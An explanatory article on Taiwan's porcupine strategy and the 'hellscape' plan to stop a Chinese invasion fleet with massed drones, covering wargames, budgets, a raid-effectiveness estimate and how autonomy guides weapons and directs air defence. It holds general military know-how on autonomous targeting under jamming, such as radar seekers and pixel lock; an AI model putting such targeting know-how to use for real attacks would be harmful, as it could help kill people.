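# Autonomy and AI in Taiwan's Asymmetric Defence and the "Hellscape" Concept

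## From the porcupine strategy to the hellscape plan

Taiwan is a self-governed island off the south-east coast of China. Beijing claims it as Chinese territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan cannot match China's armed forces in ships or jets, so for nearly two decades American analysts, and later some of Taiwan's own commanders, have argued for an asymmetric defence, usually called the porcupine strategy. Taiwan would rely on many small, mobile, hidden weapons instead of a few large ones, so that an invasion would bring heavier losses than China would accept. The newer "hellscape" plan builds on this strategy by filling the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines to delay or defeat an invasion fleet. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US forces in the Pacific, made the term famous in June 2024 when he used it to describe what American forces would do.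 Since early 2026 analysts have recast the hellscape as a plan that Taiwan could carry out itself, which is a harder task.

### The invasion problem

To invade Taiwan, China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), would have to carry tens of thousands of soldiers, perhaps hundreds of thousands, across a strait about 170 km wide, land them under fire and keep them supplied along the same route. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how the war unfolds in wargames. The PLA first attacks Taiwan's satellites, networks and navigation signals, then strikes aircraft, ships, missile launchers, radars and headquarters. The fleet crosses only after these attacks. Troops who get off the beaches still have to fight through mountain passes and dense cities to reach Taipei.

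Few beaches on Taiwan's western shore can take a large landing force, so the defenders know roughly where to look. By one estimate that Pettyjohn and Campbell cite, the Chinese navy has enough amphibious ships to land 19,000 troops in one trip. The Allies landed 156,115 on the first day in Normandy. The PLA also plans to requisition civilian ships, which the estimate excludes, so the total could be higher. Even so, the landing ships would have to make many trips, and any ship that Taiwan damages on the first crossing is missing from the later ones. Taiwan therefore needs to stop only enough ships to defeat the landing, not destroy the PLA.

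### Some terms

An uncrewed system is an aircraft, boat, submarine or ground vehicle with nobody aboard. If a person steers it over a radio link, it is remote-controlled. It is autonomous to the extent that it can navigate, find a target or attack without a person directing that step. A boat can therefore be autonomous in following a planned route but still wait for a human to pick the target. Annett, Bitterman and Giordano (2026), in *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, an article from the US National Defense University, warn that military briefings confuse "remote", "autonomous" and "automatic". An automatic weapon in this sense gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger, as a simple sea mine does.

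The distinction matters in practice because of jamming, which drowns out radio or satellite-navigation signals so that weapons lose their control link or their position fix. A remote-controlled drone usually can't complete its mission after losing its link, while one with enough autonomy can continue.

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the work of finding and following the enemy. It provides the information for the kill chain, the steps from detecting a target to hitting it and checking the result. The War Zone's *Blind, See, Kill* quotes Admiral John Aquilino, Paparo's predecessor, listing the American steps in August 2023 as find, fix, target, track, employ and assess. "Fix" means locating the target precisely, and "employ" means firing. If one step fails, the weapon may never launch, or may arrive after the ship has moved.

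The porcupine strategy and both versions of the hellscape are denial strategies, meaning they aim to deter an attack by making it likely to fail rather than by threatening punishment afterwards.

### A strategy that Taiwan half adopted

In the 1990s Taiwan gave up on retaking the Chinese mainland and focused on defending its own territory. Its planners still expected a fairly conventional fight, with a smaller but better force counterattacking the Chinese fleet and air force, backed by American power. This became unrealistic as the PLA modernised. In 2008 William Murray, a professor at the US Naval War College, proposed the alternative that gave the porcupine strategy its name. Murray argued that Taiwan should stop buying large, expensive weapons that Chinese missiles could easily find and destroy, and instead buy many small, mobile ones. Murray's examples were truck-mounted anti-ship missiles,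 rocket launchers and attack helicopters, together with hardened shelters to help them survive the opening bombardment.

Other American analysts worked out the strategy in more detail. In 2009 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described successive rings of missiles, mines and beach defences. In 2014 the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, another Washington think tank, proposed a kind of guerrilla war at sea, with midget submarines, fast attack craft and mines. It also recommended that Taiwan shift air-defence spending from fighter jets to mobile missile launchers, and RAND gave the same advice in 2016. Both institutes concluded that their proposals would give Taiwan stronger deterrence and cost less than its planned purchases.

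Taiwan's military made the approach official in 2017, when Admiral Lee Hsi-min, then chief of the general staff, introduced the Overall Defense Concept. Under it, the armed forces would survive the first strike, defeat the Chinese navy in coastal waters and finish off the landing force at the beach. Lee also changed the definition of winning from destroying the enemy's forces completely to "foiling the PLA's mission" of invading the island and taking political control.

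Taiwan's budget still favours the kind of weapon Murray wanted the country to stop buying. Pettyjohn and Campbell put the cost of eight home-built submarines at $16 billion, an upgrade of the existing F-16 fighters at $4.5 billion and 66 new F-16s at $8.1 billion, for a total of $28.6 billion. The government's proposed drone package in summer 2026 was worth about $6.6 billion, according to *Taiwan needs a ‘hornet’s nest’ of drones to deter conflict* (Blanchard, 2026). The ratio of more than four to one is rough because the programmes cover different years, but the gap is large.

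The case for fighter jets is that Chinese aircraft regularly enter Taiwan's air defence identification zone, and Taiwan needs aircraft to intercept them, which hidden missile launchers cannot do. Pettyjohn and Campbell accept that the F-16s may have a role in these everyday encounters, but object that they are less useful, and less likely to survive, in a war. The disagreement is about which Chinese threat Taiwan should spend money to counter, and a government that faces incursions every day will tend to spend on those.

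Critics fault Taiwan's preparations as well as its spending. Taiwan has bought a limited number of long-range anti-ship missiles and plans to expand its minelaying fleet from four ships to 14, but it struggles to keep soldiers, and the quality of training varies widely. For Pettyjohn and Campbell, the main problem is that the military lacks a clear doctrine for asymmetric war. Without one, planners find it hard to justify what they buy, and units have no shared idea of how they would fight. Senior officials in the Trump administration have been blunter, accusing Taipei of "an alarming lack of urgency".

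### Paparo's month

The American hellscape plan addressed a different problem, which was what US forces could do in the first weeks, before most of them had arrived. Paparo described the plan to Josh Rogin, a columnist for The Washington Post, on the sidelines of a defence forum in Singapore, and Rogin published it on 10 June 2024. Paparo said China wants a "short, sharp war" that is over before other countries can organise a response. According to The Washington Times (2024) and a Taipei Times editorial, he intended the US military to send thousands of uncrewed submarines, surface vessels and aircraft into the Strait as soon as the invasion fleet began to move. These would make the invaders' lives "utterly miserable for a month", giving US forces time for "the rest of everything".

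That last phrase describes the plan's main purpose, which was to use drones to hold the PLA up while Taiwanese, American and partner forces assembled a full response. Naval News' *Breaking Down the U.S. Navy’s ‘Hellscape’ in Detail* calls it a delaying action and suggests that Marine and Army units built for island fighting might follow, along with aircraft carrier groups for the longer campaign. Paparo would not say which weapons were involved, but he said the plan was "real" and "deliverable".

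Naval News assumes that Washington would see an invasion coming days or weeks ahead and could ship drones forward in standard containers. But Paparo assumed that Xi Jinping, China's leader, wants to strike by surprise. If the surprise worked, the drones would have to be in the region already or fly or sail a long way to reach the fight.

Accounts of the word's origin conflict. Pettyjohn and Campbell credit Paparo with coining it in June 2024, and Paparo told a House committee, "I inadvertently coined the phrase 'hellscape'", as quoted in Defense Daily's *INDOPACOM Commander Praises LUCAS And MEROPS Drones*. Easton (2026), in *Crossing a Hellscape*, a research note for the Naval War College, dates the command's first use to August 2023, and the record from the time supports that date. On 28 August 2023 Aquilino told a defence-technology conference in Washington, "There is a term, 'Hellscape,'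 that we use." The command was therefore using the word more than nine months before Rogin's column. Aviation Week's *Invade Taiwan?* printed the remark that autumn and described a concept that the command had developed in secret over several years. The remark was easy to miss, since The War Zone quoted the same talk at length without it. Paparo publicly added the one-month duration and its purpose.

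### Replicator and after

The weapons were supposed to come largely from Replicator, a Pentagon programme that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced at the same conference. It aimed for thousands of "attritable" drones, meaning cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. Hicks presented Replicator as a faster way of buying and said the Pentagon would not ask for new money in the first year. By June 2024 The Washington Times was describing it as a $1 billion effort. Aviation Week reported that the first priority was a common software package that could run on machines that fly, float or drive. Two weeks later DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a related project to let commercial drones continue part of a mission after losing their control link.

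There is little evidence of what Replicator delivered. Hicks announced the first deliveries to the Pacific command in May 2024, but DefenseScoop (2024) noted in September that details remained sparse. In January 2025 a US Navy official said that the first drones were on track for the August deadline, according to *US Navy confirms drone ‘hellscape’ for use against PLA in Taiwan Strait* (Choi, 2025). A forecast made seven months before the deadline does not show that the thousands of drones arrived. A year after the deadline, Easton still described Replicator as a programme that "reportedly aims" to field them.

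The Pentagon has since started buying drones in far larger numbers. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Beyond the Gauntlet* describes Drone Dominance, a competition in which each phase brings larger orders, up to 150,000 drones, and fewer manufacturers. The price ceiling falls to $2,300 a drone, a little under half the initial ceiling. The drones are modelled on the small attack drones used in Ukraine, which pilots fly through an onboard camera. They are cheap partly because they have a short range, so in the Taiwan Strait they would mainly be useful if launched from Taiwan or from a ship dangerously close to it.

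Paparo has kept making the general argument. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, he listed cheap, massed, uncrewed and autonomous systems among three trends changing warfare, according to Defense.info's *Admiral Paparo’s April 2026 Posture Statement* (2026). A month later, Defense One (2026) quoted him on "cheap kill, at scale", which he said has made amphibious and other assaults much more costly than US doctrine assumes. In the same article, General Xavier Brunson, who commands US forces in Korea, disputed that drones are the lesson of Ukraine.

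The weapons Paparo says he needs are more traditional than his rhetoric. At a defence forum in California on 5 December 2026, he said that anti-ship weapons would be the most important in a Taiwan war, and that the United States had largely preserved its stock of them during its war with Iran. *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (Altman, 2026) reports that he also said his command needs air-defence interceptors, long-range cruise missiles and air-to-air weapons. This is consistent with what he told Rogin, because the American version of the plan uses drones to open the battle but still relies on expensive missiles to win it.

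Washington has long declined to say in advance whether American forces would join that battle. The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 does not name Taiwan, but, as Pettyjohn and Campbell point out, it commits the Pentagon to a "strong denial defense" along the First Island Chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. The Pentagon also tells allies in the strategy to spend and do much more themselves.

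### A plan for Taiwan to run

Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that the hellscape makes more sense as Taiwan's plan than as America's, because US drones would have to come from farther away unless the United States stationed troops on Taiwan. Longer-range drones cost more, so the same money buys fewer, and the plan depends on having enough to swamp the enemy. Taiwan's forces would launch from the shore that the invasion fleet is trying to reach. They could begin attacking with their longest-range weapons when the fleet was about 80 km away, and use their smallest and cheapest drones in the last few kilometres.

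The reasoning on cost is sound, but basing the drones in Taiwan also leaves them more exposed. Drones in a warehouse in Taichung would be within reach of the opening Chinese bombardment, which drones on Guam or aboard a submarine are much more likely to escape. Pettyjohn and Campbell accept this, and want Taiwan's units to spend the first phase of the war hiding and surviving, and to save their weapons for the crossing. The Taiwanese hellscape therefore depends on the same concealment and mobility that Murray called for in 2008 and that Taiwan has been slow to build.

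Making the plan Taiwan's own also changes its goal. Paparo needed to delay an invasion for a month, until other forces could take over. Taiwan cannot rely on such a handover because American forces may not come, so Pettyjohn and Campbell's version aims for Taiwan to defeat the landing on its own. This is much harder, and evidence that massed drones can slow a fleet does not show that they can defeat a landing.

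In September 2023, two weeks after Aquilino's remark, Taiwan's defence ministry called for about 7,700 drones over five years. By August 2026 the government wanted the military to acquire more than 210,000. American officials had by then begun to talk as though the plan belonged to Taipei. Paparo had spoken of turning the Taiwan Strait into a hellscape, but in July 2026 Raymond Greene, the de facto US ambassador, told a drone forum in Taichung that nothing would deter war better than "turning Taiwan into a hornet's nest" of drones in the air, on the sea and under it. A day earlier President Lai Ching-te had called asymmetric weapons "a race against time", Blanchard reported.

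Taiwan's officers have been more guarded about their progress. Buckley and Chang Chien (2026), in *Taiwan Building Drones to Repel Any Future Chinese Invasion*, followed the island's annual military exercises that August. Lieutenant General Huang Wen-chi, the defence ministry's head of strategic planning, told lawmakers that the drone effort had started relatively late and that the military was at first "trying things out". He said this had begun to change over the past two years. The military has recently set up a Littoral Combat Command to combine drones with mobile missiles and artillery along the coast. Pettyjohn told the reporters that Taiwan still risks neglecting organisation and doctrine by concentrating on the technology. Shu Hsiao-huang, a researcher at a Taipei institute that the defence ministry supports, thought the army's front-line operations would have to change completely,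 and doubted that this would be easy for a force that has not "experienced the crucible of war".

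## How massed drones are meant to stop an invasion fleet

Pettyjohn and Campbell's detailed account of how those front-line operations could work starts from the "four rings" that RAND proposed for Taiwan in 2009. In RAND's plan, long-range anti-ship missiles thin out the fleet, dense minefields slow the remaining ships, mobile units fire short-range missiles at the landing craft, and troops on the beach attack whoever gets ashore. Pettyjohn and Campbell add drones to every ring, which gives Taiwan many more shots than it could afford with missiles alone. They expect Chinese jamming and bombing to break Taiwan's networks, so its weapons would attack any ship they came across instead of picking out the most valuable targets from a distance. The attacks would become denser closer to the shore.

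### From 80 km out to the beach

The outer layer runs from 80 km to 40 km offshore. The fleet would gather here with fighters overhead and warships, decoys and militia boats crowded around the troop transports. Taiwan would need only the fleet's rough position and heading, which high-altitude drones or balloons over the island could provide. Underwater drones would probably strike first, followed by explosive boats and one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves by hitting their targets. Taiwan would mix the drones with cheap decoys and a few cruise missiles.

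Even a large destroyer carries a limited number of interceptors, the missiles it fires at incoming weapons. A crew that cannot tell a decoy from a cruise missile has to shoot at both, and once its launchers are empty the ship is open to the next attack. The drones' warheads are unlikely to sink a ship, but they can wreck the electronics it uses to sense, navigate and communicate. Damage that stops a ship from doing its task without sinking it is called a mission kill. Pettyjohn and Campbell think that putting ships out of action for several days would slow the invasion, and might stall it, because the transports have to cross many times. Fewer ships would reach the next layer of defences, and they would arrive late and with fewer interceptors.

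Between 40 km and 5 km from the coast, the large amphibious ships would stop and send out landing craft in a fixed order. The landing craft would leave the warships' protection, carrying only guns and shoulder-fired missiles. Taiwan's drones would lay mines in their path, and lay more whenever the PLA cleared a lane. The mines would slow the landing craft and force them onto predictable routes. Salvos of 15 to 20 attack drones could then hit them from several directions at once, and any that swerved to escape would run into more mines.

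Taiwan does not yet have much of the equipment for this layer. Its current mines weigh at least 600 kg, too much for most drones to carry, so Pettyjohn and Campbell want a new mine that weighs 100 kg or less. They also want Taiwan to protect the minelaying drones by developing a version of an Iranian missile that circles while waiting for aircraft. Even the faster Iranian model cannot catch a fighter jet, so such missiles would mainly threaten drones and slower aircraft.

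The beaches are small, so the landing craft would make the last 5 km in waves of about 20. At 15 knots the run would take nearly 11 minutes, though a hovercraft could do it in under three. At this range the defenders could see their targets, so they would no longer need satellites to find them. They would fire small piloted drones, guided rockets and short-range missiles from tripods and pickup trucks hidden in towns and woods.

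Landing craft have to stay still on the beach while they unload. Taiwan would aim its heavier weapons at them, because a wrecked craft blocks the next wave and cannot go back for more troops. Small drones would attack the infantry, and mines would close the few exits. Pettyjohn and Campbell advise against using artillery here, since the shells would set off the mines and open a path. If the outer layers had worked, the soldiers would be landing in the wrong places, perhaps without their commanders or heavy weapons.

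Every layer depends on keeping Chinese aircraft from circling over Taiwan and hunting the launch crews. The PLA could fly at least 100 fighter sorties every two hours. Taiwan's mobile air-defence units would hide with their radars off and fire mainly when the drone crews were about to attack. Taiwan has few such units to spare. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect its long-range batteries to be among the first losses. The three short-range systems Taiwan ordered in November 2025, for about $690 million, are due in February 2031.

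### What one raid would do

Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a single raid by 100 one-way drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would damage about 10 ships. They multiply four assumed rates for each type of weapon, and the table shows how many weapons are left after each step.

| Step | Drones | Cruise missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 100 | 50 |
| Work properly | 50 (50%) | 45 (90%) |
| Get through the defences and hit a ship | 25 (50%) | 22.5 (50%) |
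| Hit a ship that is not already hit | 12.5 (50%) | 11.3 (50%) |
| Disable or sink it | 2.5 (20%) | 7.9 (70%) |

One drone in 40 therefore disables a ship, compared with about one missile in six. A Harpoon missile costs around $1.4 million, so at these rates drones are the cheaper way to disable a ship if each costs less than about $220,000.

The missiles do three quarters of the damage, which is surprising for a plan built around drones. The drones should help mainly by using up interceptors so that more missiles get through, but the calculation omits this effect and adds the drone and missile results. The missiles' 50% chance of getting through may already include the drones' help, in which case missiles fired alone would do worse. Otherwise, the estimate of 10 ships is too low.

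The assumed rates are judgements, and the one for slow propeller drones looks generous because it gives them the same 50% chance of reaching a ship as a cruise missile. In October 2023, Iranian-backed militias sent two one-way drones against al-Asad airbase in Iraq. US forces shot down one, and the other got through damaged (CNAS, 2025). That matches the assumed rate, but two drones are very little evidence. The Institute for the Study of War's *A Defense of Taiwan with Ukrainian Characteristics* (2024) warns that air defences in Ukraine have performed well enough to cast doubt on Taiwan scenarios in which most missiles get through. If only a quarter of the weapons reached a ship, the raid would disable five ships.

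The Chinese navy has more than 140 major surface combatants, such as destroyers and frigates. Disabling 140 ships at a constant 10 per raid would take 14 raids, using 1,400 drones and 700 missiles. The missiles would be harder to supply than the drones. Washington has approved the sale of 464 Harpoons to Taiwan since 2020, and in 2025 Taiwan was reportedly buying 232 more of its own Hsiung Feng missiles. Those 696 missiles would fall four short of the number needed, so Taiwan would also have to draw on its older stock.

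These warships are only a point of comparison, because the soldiers would travel in amphibious ships and requisitioned civilian vessels. To defeat the landing, Taiwan would have to disable enough of those transports, possibly far fewer than 140. But weapons that attack any ship they find will also hit escorts, supply ships and decoys. If one ship in five carried troops, for example, an average raid would disable two transports.

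The rates would change between raids. They could improve as the fleet ran out of interceptors and lost its formation. They could also get worse, because Taiwan would lose launchers, Chinese crews would learn what to expect, and more weapons would be wasted on ships that earlier raids had already hit. In Ukraine, according to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia has kept changing its mix of drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles to gain temporary advantages over the defences. Taiwan would have much less time to experiment, because Pettyjohn and Campbell want the heaviest losses on the first crossing.

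The estimate also doesn't separate ships that sink from ships that are only disabled. A disabled transport may be repaired in a port on the other side of the Strait and return to the war, and it might even launch its landing craft before it turns back. Explosive boats are more likely to sink a large ship because they hit it at the waterline. Pettyjohn and Campbell want these boats to be able to set out from the east coast and approach the fleet from several sides, but most of Taiwan's boats lack the range.

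### Evidence from exercises

Pettyjohn and Campbell say that Taiwan should test and refine their plan. Two years earlier, they and Hannah Dennis ran a tabletop exercise in which participants worked out how each side might use drones in a war over Taiwan. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), which combines the exercise with case studies of Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, is less optimistic than the hellscape concept. It concludes that China's forces were then better placed to use drones in an invasion than Taiwan's or America's, and that drones alone would not win the war for the defenders.

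China already had a large and varied fleet of fairly cheap drones, while Taiwan and the United States lacked both the numbers and the right mix. Distance also put American forces at a disadvantage. Chinese drones could fly from hardened bases on the mainland, CNAS (2024) noted when it released its report, but even bases in the northern Philippines are 400 miles from the fighting, according to The Maritime Executive's *Study*. The report therefore suggested that Washington consider storing shorter-range drones on Taiwan before a war, while weighing the political risk. The later plan for a Taiwanese hellscape removes the distance problem, but Taiwan still has to build the stocks it lacked in 2024.

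Other exercises have been more encouraging. The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* reports that swarms of cheap drones were decisive in defending Taiwan in wargames by the US Air Force and RAND. Those drones were networked, however. In a 2020 RAND study that CNAS cites, hundreds of them guided American long-range missiles to the fleet. These results support using drones as scouts when data links work. They provide little evidence about the outer layer of the Taiwanese plan, where the drones would do much of the attacking themselves and could not count on any links.

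### Drones and money

Taiwan can make an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, and the government wants 180,000 a year by 2028. By Pettyjohn and Campbell's figures, Ukraine makes more drones every two days than Taiwan makes in a year. The value of Taiwan's drone industry grew by nearly 80% from 2023 to 2024. If the number of drones it makes grew at that rate every year, reaching the target would take about five years.

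Range is a bigger problem than numbers for the outer layer. The 1,400 drones in the 14 raids equal about two months of current production, but most of the drones Taiwan makes could not fly far enough. Pettyjohn and Campbell want a range of at least 300 km, so that crews can launch from anywhere on the island and the drones can search for targets when they arrive. Taiwan's industry is much closer to supplying drones for the last 5 km, where small ones are useful and the landing craft are poorly defended. Taiwan could therefore build the inner half of the hellscape first, though the fleet would then arrive with most of its ships and interceptors left.

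Imports fill some of the gap. According to FlightGlobal, the United States approved the sale of just over 1,000 loitering munitions in 2024. These are one-way drones that can circle while they look for a target. But 720 were Switchblade 300s, a small model for use against nearby troops. American deliveries are also slow, and some Taiwanese lawmakers feel arms deals with the United States have "fleeced" them. Building drones in Taiwan costs more than building them elsewhere because Taiwan avoids Chinese parts. In December 2025, Taiwanese and Polish industry groups agreed to build a supply chain without Chinese parts.

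Manufacturers are more willing to expand if they expect steady government orders, but Taiwan's politicians gave them little certainty in 2026. Chuang's *Taiwan to draft new drone budget after defense bill cuts* (2026) reports that the legislature, where opposition parties can outvote the government, cut drone purchases from a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about $39 billion). On 18 June the cabinet proposed a separate bill to spend NT$210 billion over six years on Taiwanese-made drones, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$6.6 billion special budget for domestic drones* (2026).

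On 27 August the legislature rejected that bill and passed the opposition's version, which had a higher spending cap of NT$240 billion "in principle". Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026) reports that any further money would need lawmakers' approval. Four days later Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan drone bill dispute leaves NT$240 billion procurement plan in limbo*, described the six-year programme as uncertain. On 3 September the cabinet approved a supplementary budget request of NT$607.6 billion ($19.12 billion) for purchases including drones and air defences. Opposition lawmakers had already rejected NT$145.7 billion of this spending once, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget* (2026).

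### Objections to the plan

The outer layer relies on the fleet running out of interceptors, but new defences could stop that from happening. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argues that jamming, false navigation signals and other defences have made drones less effective in Ukraine since late summer 2024, and expects such advances to limit cheap semi-autonomous weapons. In advice to the Pentagon, CNAS judged high-power microwaves, which disable electronics with a burst of energy, to be the technology most capable of defeating swarms. Microwave weapons or lasers on Chinese ships would be a serious problem for Taiwan because they can keep firing as long as they have power.

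Cheap interceptor drones also threaten the plan. Ukraine has used a $15,000 model to shoot down thousands of Russia's Geran drones, the kind Pettyjohn and Campbell have in mind for the outer layer. They cite this as a reason for Taiwan to buy interceptors, but China could also launch them from its ships. To overcome better defences, they propose attacking with many kinds of weapon at once. Lasers and microwaves cannot stop a mine or an underwater drone, and the landing craft have weak defences of any kind. This is convincing for the inner layers, but in the outer layer the plan would have to rely more on underwater weapons and cruise missiles and less on cheap aircraft.

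Ukraine may also be a poor guide to a war at sea. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) notes that the war there is largely fought on land, and argues for undersea drones in the Strait. Small drones that work well over a trench would struggle with the distances and weather 80 km offshore. Pettyjohn and Campbell accept this, so they reserve small drones for the shore and call for outer-layer weapons that can cope with rough seas. Bad weather would hamper the invaders too, since landing craft need calm water.

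Some of Ukraine's experience does apply to Taiwan. In the Institute for the Study of War's study, Riley Bailey and Frederick Kagan note that a successful landing ends in ground combat, where the lessons apply directly. Ukraine also used explosive boats and anti-ship missiles to deny Russia control of parts of the Black Sea. This is the best precedent for the plan, although Ukraine did it over many months and did not have to stop a large fleet in a single crossing.

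The Taiwanese military might not use the drones in this way even if it had them. Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude from the limited public information that its planners see drones mainly as scouts and spotters, and would use them to attack only nearby troops and vehicles. A training centre in Tainan teaches little beyond the basic operation of small models. Pettyjohn and Campbell propose a review of how the forces would use drones, part of it published, and regular "Drone Labs" where soldiers, conscripts and engineers would try out tactics together. The 2024 study partly supports the planners' caution, as it found that drones in Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh were most effective when they worked with artillery. But spotting for artillery would not stop ships 60 km out, so Taiwan needs a doctrine for attacking them whichever weapons it prefers.

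China could also avoid the hellscape by blockading Taiwan instead of invading. The Belfer Center considers this Beijing's most likely strategy, and expects that American leaders would then limit autonomous weapons to tasks such as gathering intelligence and laying smart mines. Attacking every approaching ship would make little sense while merchant ships were still trying to reach Taiwan's ports. Pettyjohn and Campbell argue, however, that only an invasion would assure Beijing of control over the island. *Lights Out?*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies report based on 26 wargames, found that a blockade would be neither low-risk nor low-cost for China and could lead to a large-scale war. Taiwan therefore still needs a defence against invasion, but money spent on the hellscape will do little to keep its power stations fuelled during a blockade.

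The hardest objection to answer concerns China's industry. China's commercial drone industry is far larger than Taiwan's, and the PLA is testing its own swarms for a possible invasion, according to *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), a study by CNA, a US research organisation unrelated to CNAS. Chinese drones could search for Taiwan's launch crews from the first day of the war. CNAS called Ukraine a cautionary tale because it kept inventing new ways to use drones, but Russia copied them and produced more drones. Taiwan does not have to match China's output, since it only has to disable enough transports, while China has to protect them on every crossing. But Taiwan's crews have to survive long enough to launch, so part of any drone budget has to go on decoys, shelters and air defences.

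## What AI does: finding ships, guiding weapons and directing the battle

Launch crews that survive the bombardment have to find the fleet, get their weapons to it and avoid wasting shots, while Chinese jamming cuts their radio links and satellite navigation. Software can do parts of this work that would otherwise need a person or a radio link. Simple software, which most people would not call AI, can steer a drone along a planned route and then towards the first large object its radar detects. Choosing between ships or coordinating hundreds of weapons at once takes more advanced software, which Taiwan's armed forces have only started to adopt.

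### Finding the fleet

Finding the Chinese fleet is the easiest step, because the fleet is large and slow and the weapons need only its rough position, speed and heading. Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that a drone flying at 60,000 feet and 200 km east of Taiwan could see across the whole Strait while keeping the island between itself and the fleet. Taiwan's own Teng Yun surveillance drone reportedly reaches only 25,000 feet, according to Kessler in the newsletter ChinaTalk, so it would have to fly closer. Small underwater drones could also wait along the approaches and report passing ships in short radio bursts. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect the basic details to get through even under jamming.

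Satellites could spot the fleet earlier, but Taiwan would depend heavily on American images. Ukraine has had access to these during its war, but Kessler doubts that Taiwan could count on the same help, because Washington might withhold it or China might disable the satellites. AI can help analysts read the images that arrive faster, but it can't replace missing ones. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense said in *Key Points of National Defense Policy* (2025) that it had asked companies for software that recognises objects in satellite images, with prototypes due in 2026.

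In July 2026 Taiwan's legislature eased limits on foreign ownership of satellite operators such as Starlink, citing Ukraine's experience. Kessler reports that analysts still see severe hurdles to Starlink entering the market. Starlink carries communications, so it could help a crew report a sighting but would not give Taiwan pictures of the fleet.

### Guiding the weapon

A crew can load a route into a drone before launch. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, the drone can estimate its position from its own speed and turns, but the error grows as it flies. The target will also have moved by the time the drone arrives. A propeller drone at 180 km/h takes about 27 minutes to cover 80 km, enough time for a ship at 15 knots to sail about 12 km. The drone therefore needs the fleet's speed and heading to estimate where to go, and its own sensor to search the area on arrival.

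In Ukraine, most drones that can steer themselves to a target use a camera and image-recognition software. Pettyjohn and Campbell think this is unlikely to work at sea, so they want a small radar that locks onto any ship. Such a radar needs no link to the shore, but ships can jam the radar itself, and Chinese militia boats would probably carry reflectors to draw weapons away from more valuable vessels. An underwater drone could recognise a ship by its sound or magnetic field. It could also let several ships pass before it explodes, which improves its chance of hitting something more valuable than an escort.

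In the last 5 km, a person can choose the target. The operator marks a landing craft on the drone's video feed, and the software keeps steering towards it if jamming cuts the radio link. Ukrainian companies have developed cheap versions of this technique, called pixel lock. A drone controlled through a thin trailing cable doesn't need a radio link.

Weapons that need no link are also harder to detect. China Brief's *PLA Insights from Ukraine's Asymmetric USV Operations* covers Chinese studies of Ukraine's explosive boats. The analysts point out that swarms of these boats still depend on remote control and that jamming can disable them. Some suggest learning from a Russian system that finds the boats by tracing their control signals. A boat that steers itself along a planned route doesn't need such signals.

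### Directing the battle

Command software merges reports from many sensors into one picture and proposes which weapon should fire at which target. Taiwan's most ambitious plan for such software is T-Dome, the air-defence network that President Lai announced in October 2025. T-Dome would shoot down aircraft and missiles, so it would help the launch crews survive but would not attack the fleet. In a second *Key Points* statement that month, Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense described an automated system that links different kinds of radar to different kinds of launcher and allocates interceptors according to the threat.

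If two radars track the same missile, the software has to recognise that there is only one. Otherwise two batteries may both fire at it. *The Perfect Swarm* (Biedrzycki, Small Wars Journal, 2026) puts the price of a Patriot interceptor at $3.7 million and notes that crews normally fire more than one at each target. Two batteries firing two interceptors each would spend $14.8 million on a missile that one battery could have engaged for half as much. According to *Weekly Arms Update* (O'Connor, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), defence minister Wellington Koo argues that adding interceptors is not enough and that using AI to merge sensor data would improve the chance of an interception.

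T-Dome also needs working radars, data links and headquarters, which are among the first things the PLA would attack. Biedrzycki expects China to try to blind the network and wants Taiwan to disperse and hide its radars. The outer layer of the hellscape avoids this weakness because its weapons need no instructions after launch. If Taiwan used both, it would rely on T-Dome's network to protect its crews but could keep attacking ships if the network failed.

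### What Taiwan has announced, bought and tested

| System | Use | What Taiwan has done |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted battlefield management platform | Directing | Announced a plan in October 2025 |
| T-Dome | Directing air defences | Announced it in October 2025 and begun linking existing systems |
| Altius drones | Finding and attacking | Funded 2,032 in the May 2026 special budget |
| Shield AI guidance | Guiding an attack drone | Tested it on the Ching Feng III |
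| Kuai Chi boat with aerial drones | Guiding | Tested them together in August 2025 |
| Coast guard drone swarm | Directing | Simulated two groups of ten drones |

The Kuai Chi is a three-ton boat that can launch weapons or blow itself up against a ship. In the August 2025 trial, Taiwan's state weapons developer put small attack drones on the boat and used a surveillance drone overhead to provide guidance. A person steers the attack drones from at most about 10 km away, Kessler reports, so the trial is evidence that Taiwan can combine boats and aircraft, but not that the combination would work without radio links. The navy requires its new boats to have a range of only 44 km, which would barely take them into the outer layer. It plans to invite the first bids in 2028 and to improve swarm control between 2029 and 2033, O'Connor and colleagues report.

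Shield AI, an American company, makes software that lets aircraft operate without a pilot or satellite navigation. Taiwan tested it on a drone for attacking armoured vehicles. This could be useful on the beaches, but recognising a tank on land differs from identifying a troopship at sea. The coast guard's drone swarm is at an earlier stage. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan working on autonomous drone swarms* reported in October 2026 that the project was moving from simulation towards flights over the sea. The swarm is meant to counter Chinese harassment in peacetime, such as damage to undersea cables.

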